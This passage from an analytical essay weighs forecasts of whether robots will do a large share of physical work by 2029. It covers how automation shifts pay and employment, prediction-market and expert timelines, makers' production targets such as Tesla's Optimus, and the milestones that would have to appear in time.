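RethinkX's *Aren't there uniquely human jobs that no machine could ever do?* (2026) argues that people overestimate the appeal of human service. It cites a study in which clinicians, without knowing the source of each answer, preferred ChatGPT's replies to patients' questions 79% of the time. However, SHRM cites an experiment in which patients strongly preferred having a human doctor present, with or without AI. Both results can be true because some patients may care who is treating them even when they can't tell the difference in the advice. Better robots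 won't change that preference, but familiarity or a large price difference might.

### Redesigning the work

Engineers can sometimes remove a hard task instead of building a robot that can do it. Hospitals already use ceiling hoists to lift patients, so a robot that works with a hoist needs to fit the sling around the patient but doesn't need the strength to lift them.

Construction offers the largest opportunity. Besides whole bathrooms, factories can make wall panels with pipes and cables already inside, so workers or robots only have to join the panels on site. If a house takes 3,000 hours of work to build and 60% of that work moves to a factory, 1,200 hours remain on site for jobs such as laying foundations and connecting the house to the street. Vernon notes that windows, doors and roof trusses are already made off site because of rising wages.

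Cheap robots could reverse this trend. Vernon suggests that a crew of general-purpose robots might bring some work back to the site, where they can cut each piece to fit and keep working with simple materials. Factory-made parts need much more planning, and a late change to the design can wipe out the savings.

Vernon estimates that 100 such robots could build most houses in a day. A house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of human work, so at human speed the robots would need 15 to 50 hours. At a third of that speed, they would still need only about two to six days. Inspections would then cause much of the delay. Vernon proposes that city inspectors watch video from the robots, which would mean changing the rules as well as the way houses are built.

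Neither method does much for existing buildings. The United States adds roughly one home a year for every hundred it has, so even if every home built from now on were easy for robots to repair, those homes would make up only about 3% of the total at the end of 2029. Owners can replace some old equipment with parts that a robot can swap, but someone has to remove the old equipment first.

### What happens to the rest of a job

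When machines take over most of a job, the remaining tasks can become more valuable or less. *Expertise* (2025), by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, explains that this depends on which tasks the machines take. A job combines easy tasks with ones that need special training, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. If machines take the easy tasks, the remaining work is more specialised and fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the hard tasks lets more people do what is left, so employment rises and pay falls.

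Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018:

| Job | What computers took over | What remained | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerk | Filing, basic arithmetic | Solving problems in the accounts | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerk | Tracking and pricing stock | Counting and stocking shelves | −13% | +175% |

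Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. To measure expertise without judging each task, they looked for rare, specialised words in the task descriptions. When the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18%. The evidence on pay is easier to interpret than the evidence on employment. As they acknowledge, the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because businesses needed a limited amount of bookkeeping.

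Automation could raise or lower pay for the same job, depending on which tasks it takes over. If robots pull cables and drill holes, electricians will spend more of their time finding faults and approving work, which should raise their pay. If AI finds the faults and a person with little training follows its instructions, pay should fall. Amazon's warehouses may see both effects. Software first took over the thinking, which left simple physical jobs that many people could do. Now that robots are taking over the physical work, Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

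Employment also depends on demand. If machines do 90% of a job, a worker who spends the whole day on the other 10% can serve ten times as many customers, so employment holds up only if demand also grows tenfold. If demand only doubles, four out of five workers have to leave. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds that workers can use the time they save to do the remaining tasks better, which can make those tasks more valuable and attract customers. This works for a surgeon who gets more time to plan a difficult operation, but less well for someone who restocks shelves.

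### New tasks for people

People also keep inventing new work. According to Autor and Thompson, about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a 2026 study by Autor and others, which finds that new work pays more because few people have the expertise it needs. Robots would create some new work, such as supervising robot fleets and repairing robot hands.

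People who lose their old jobs often don't get the new ones. Autor and Thompson point out that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. Past machines were also too specialised to learn the new tasks, but a general-purpose robot might learn one from a video as quickly as a person could. If so, new tasks would delay full automation only for as long as machines took to learn them. RethinkX also argues that the few roles people value because a human does them couldn't employ billions of people.

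This disagreement is mostly about later decades. RethinkX expects that machines will be able to do virtually everything in the 2040s. Autor and Thompson are unsure about 2040 but highly confident that in 2030 most adults will still work for a living, in jobs much like today's.

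## Weighing the forecasts for 2029

Two people can forecast useful robots ten years apart without disagreeing, if one means a robot that can do housework and the other means robots doing most of the world's housework. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the number of years until their median forecast, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Comparing dates therefore requires checking whether each forecast concerns capability, cost or the share of work done by robots, and whether it covers physical work at all.

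### Forecasts of capability and cost

In September 2025, Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher who co-founded Physical Intelligence, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that his median date for when robots would be capable of running a household entirely by themselves was 2030. That suggests slightly less than even odds by the end of 2029. Such a robot might still be unable to rewire a house or lift a patient, so it could be unable to do most manual work.

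Denain and Rivière published their study of robot production with a series of forecasting questions on Metaculus, which lists ten questions in the series. The table shows the site's robotics questions most directly relevant to 2029, including some older ones.

| Question | Estimate | As of | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will robots on sale be able to build a PC unaided? | August 2030 | June 2026 | Capability |
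| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house unaided? | August 2032 | December 2026 | Capability |
| When will someone develop a reliable, general household robot? | August 2032 | October 2025 | Capability |
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% | July 2026 | Cost |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | December 2026 | Share |
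| Will robots spread widely in US households before 2033? | 3.77 criteria met | December 2026 | Share |

All three capability dates fall after 2029, but forecasters may still see some chance of arrival by then. For the household robot, Metaculus (2024) showed a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Metaculus ranges normally cover the middle half of the forecast, which would leave about a one in four chance of such a robot by April 2029.

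Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were more optimistic about a similar question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. In December 2025 they gave a 49% chance that one would be developed before 2030, down from 67% in January. Their confidence fell even though robots improved that year.

Forecasters instead became more confident in a cheap robot. The estimated chance of a robot that learns from video and sells for under $20,000 was 45% in October 2025 and 74% on Metaculus the following July. Some humanoids already sell for less than $20,000, so the main remaining condition is that the robot can learn. But a $20,000 robot that learns slowly and works at a third of human speed could meet the question's title and still cost more than a worker in many countries.

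These forecasts come from small groups. Only 19 people had answered Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, and 16 had answered the question about the house. Forecasters also rely on companies' plans. Metaculus' estimate for the most drone deliveries in any year before 2031 is 500 million, and the factors listed under it include that Amazon alone expects to make 500 million a year by the end of the decade. A forecast that agrees with a company's plan may therefore not be independent evidence for it.

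### Makers' targets

Robot makers' targets are mostly about production, so they bear on the share threshold. Tesla started making Optimus on its new line in Fremont, California, in October 2026. The line has a planned capacity of a million robots a year, but Musk said it would need at least another year to reach 20,000 a week (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). In December he said Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

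If Tesla made about 400 robots a week in August 2026, it would have to double its output about every three months to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. World output of humanoids has been doubling every six months. If Tesla succeeded, the production estimates would change a great deal, because it alone would then be making about a million robots a year, five times what Denain and Rivière assume for the whole world at that date.

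There is little evidence yet that Tesla is on course. It published no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales in its third-quarter results, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Musk also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. That warning deserves more weight than his targets because he has good reason to sound optimistic and a long record of doing so.

Other makers have gone further. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, mentions a humanoid company's chief executive who said humanoids would be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. In the fast production case, only 2.1 million humanoids would exist worldwide at the end of 2029, including those in factories.

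### Forecasts of expert-level AI and full automation

Some recent forecasts don't clearly include physical work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

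Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has advanced very quickly because people can check results easily. Once AI can do AI research, a year could bring as much progress as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he lists measures researchers could use to check such progress, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

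None of those measures shows whether a machine can do an expert's physical work, such as a plumber loosening a stuck valve. Patel's forecast is best treated as evidence about the quality of robots' software, which is only one condition for capable robots. If AI that good appeared in 2028, it might be able to steer existing robots about as well as skilled teleoperators do, and probably faster. It would still have to work with the hands, batteries and factories available by then.

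Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a November discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and thinks an intelligence explosion will more likely than not produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance of that at around 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040.

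It is unclear whether Erdil's new date of 2040 for full automation includes physical work. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, he discussed the automation of everything people can do remotely, and Patel asked why that would take another 30 years. If the 2040 date includes physical work, Erdil's forecast is now at least 15 years earlier than it was less than two years ago. If it covers only remote work, the automation of physical work would probably come later still. Either way, he considers full automation by 2029 unlikely.

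Erdil also made a forecast that people can check soon. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

The AI Impacts survey is now mainly useful as history. Its forecasts have shifted by decades within a year and with a change of phrasing, so they can't settle a question about 2029. In the 2023 round, researchers' combined answers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. That 69-year gap comes largely from how the questions were worded. A year earlier, the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

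### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI researchers have been too optimistic about robots' manual skills and too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. In the survey's 2016 round, the median forecast was a 50% chance that a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker by about 2022. Respondents expected machines to need several more decades to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. AI now proves such theorems, while the best laundry robots in early 2026 were still 1.7 to more than ten times slower than people. Faster-than-expected progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that robots will soon beat forecasts too.

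Sales pitches for humanoids have also changed less than the robots have. Brooks says a slide from one of his 1998 talks made much the same case that humanoid companies make today.

Brooks has published the most systematic record of dated robot predictions. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reviews them in mid-2026:

| Prediction | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| Robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 |
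| Robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2028 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, and by 2040 "I hope!" |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 |

He has already counted the first two as correct because he sees no progress towards either. He separately predicted in 2025 that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If that is right, no robot will pass the capability threshold by 2029.

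His good score is less impressive than it looks, because a "not before" prediction also counts as correct if the event never happens. The score shows that he was right to doubt the early dates, but not that he can predict when events will happen. He was sometimes too optimistic when he predicted that something would happen by a certain date. For example, he expected frequent suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and they haven't happened.

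One of Brooks's "not before" predictions has arguably failed. He said that no driverless taxi service before 2032 would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, but Waymo already offers something very close to that. He objects that people help Waymo's cars remotely, yet he allows such help when judging another prediction, about driverless taxis in 50 cities.

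Some of his evidence against humanoids is also out of date. In January 2026 he wrote that their batteries last minutes rather than hours, but some now run for several hours.

State of AI, another sceptical source, also made a mistake. Its review of its own predictions admits that it was wrong about investment in humanoids, which rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, but maintains that it was right about the product. Investment can rise without robots becoming more useful, so a funding boom shouldn't count as evidence that they work.

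Most of these forecasters gain from being believed. Levine and Musk need investors and staff, and Brooks runs a rival robot company. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of the robot maker Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. Dogrusoz thought the idea was right but the technology wasn't ready.

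### Combining several conditions

For robots to do a large share of physical work by the end of 2029, at least four things have to happen. Software has to handle unfamiliar tasks, robot bodies have to last, factories have to make enough robots, and employers have to adopt them. The probabilities below illustrate the method and are not estimates.

Suppose each condition has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four come true is only about 6% (0.5⁴).

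But the conditions probably aren't independent. Software that could handle almost any manual task would attract money for better robot hands and new factories. If success with software raises the chance of each other condition to 80%, the chance of meeting all four is 26% (0.5 × 0.8³). Each of those three conditions still has a 50% chance overall if its chance falls to 20% when the software fails. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of each condition and still differ fourfold on the chance of meeting them all.

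Timing has the opposite effect. Suppose the 50% chance for software consists of a 20% chance of success by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance of success later. Suppose also that each of the other three conditions has an 80% chance if software succeeds early, but only a 30% chance if it succeeds late, because so little time remains. The chance of meeting all four conditions is then about 11% (0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.3 × 0.3³).

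People can also get a low probability just by listing more conditions. Ten conditions with an 80% chance each give 11% when multiplied together, though each looks likely. Several of the ten may be the same problem, or may be avoidable. For example, a robot with short-lived hands can use suction cups for some jobs, and robot arms at redesigned workstations can replace humanoids.

Fewer conditions have to be met for robots to be able to do most manual work than for them to actually do a quarter of it. With the same illustrative numbers, software and durable bodies together have a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8), compared with 26% for all four conditions. Anyone who thinks the second outcome is more likely than the first should be able to explain which specialised machines would do the work instead.

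### Signs that would have to appear in time

Each claim about 2029 remains realistic only if the signs below appear by the dates shown. The dates are rough estimates, counted back from 2029 to allow time for testing, manufacturing and adoption. Several of the latest known results are from February 2026.

| Claim | Sign | Latest date | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A robot assembles unfamiliar furniture unaided, in one uncut video | End of 2027 | Places planks only |
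| Capability | A robot hand lasts a million grips with real objects | Mid-2028 | Ratings of 300,000–500,000 |
| Capability | Robots succeed in 95% of unfamiliar tasks in an outside test | End of 2028 | 60–80% in a maker's own tests |
| Cost | A robot folds mixed laundry at human speed | End of 2027 | 1.7 to over 10 times slower |
| Cost | Customers report one supervisor for every ten robots on varied work | End of 2028 | Makers seldom publish this |
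| Share | Makers ship 200,000 humanoids a year, over half to factories and warehouses | End of 2027 | 64,000 a year, and 18% in early 2026 |
| Share | Factories make 2 million robots a year that take over people's work | End of 2028 | Far fewer |

If a robot first assembles unfamiliar furniture in 2028, its makers will have only a year or two to make it reliable at that job and many others. If it succeeds 95% of the time at the end of 2028, they would have a year to reach 99% and confirm it on each task. A hand that passes its wear test in mid-2028 could be in production by spring 2029 if the remaining work takes about ten months. A less durable hand would also be enough if it were cheap and users could replace it in minutes.

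In the last row, "a large share" is assumed to mean a quarter of US physical work, or the work of about 14 million full-time workers. Four million robots could do that if they worked at human speed for 20 hours a day. If output doubled during 2028 to 2 million a year and doubled again in 2029, factories would make about 4.3 million robots in those two years, and nearly all would have to go to the United States. An output of 2 million a year at the end of 2028 would be almost three times the humanoid output in the fast case, so most of the robots would have to be arms or other machines. If 5% counts as a large share, only about 800,000 robots are needed, and this sign could come later.

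Tesla should provide early evidence. In October 2026 Musk promised a video within one or two months, so by about 21 December, showing Optimus doing things nobody had programmed in advance. To count as the first sign in the table, the video would have to show the robot finishing a whole unfamiliar assembly job in one take, with no one steering it.
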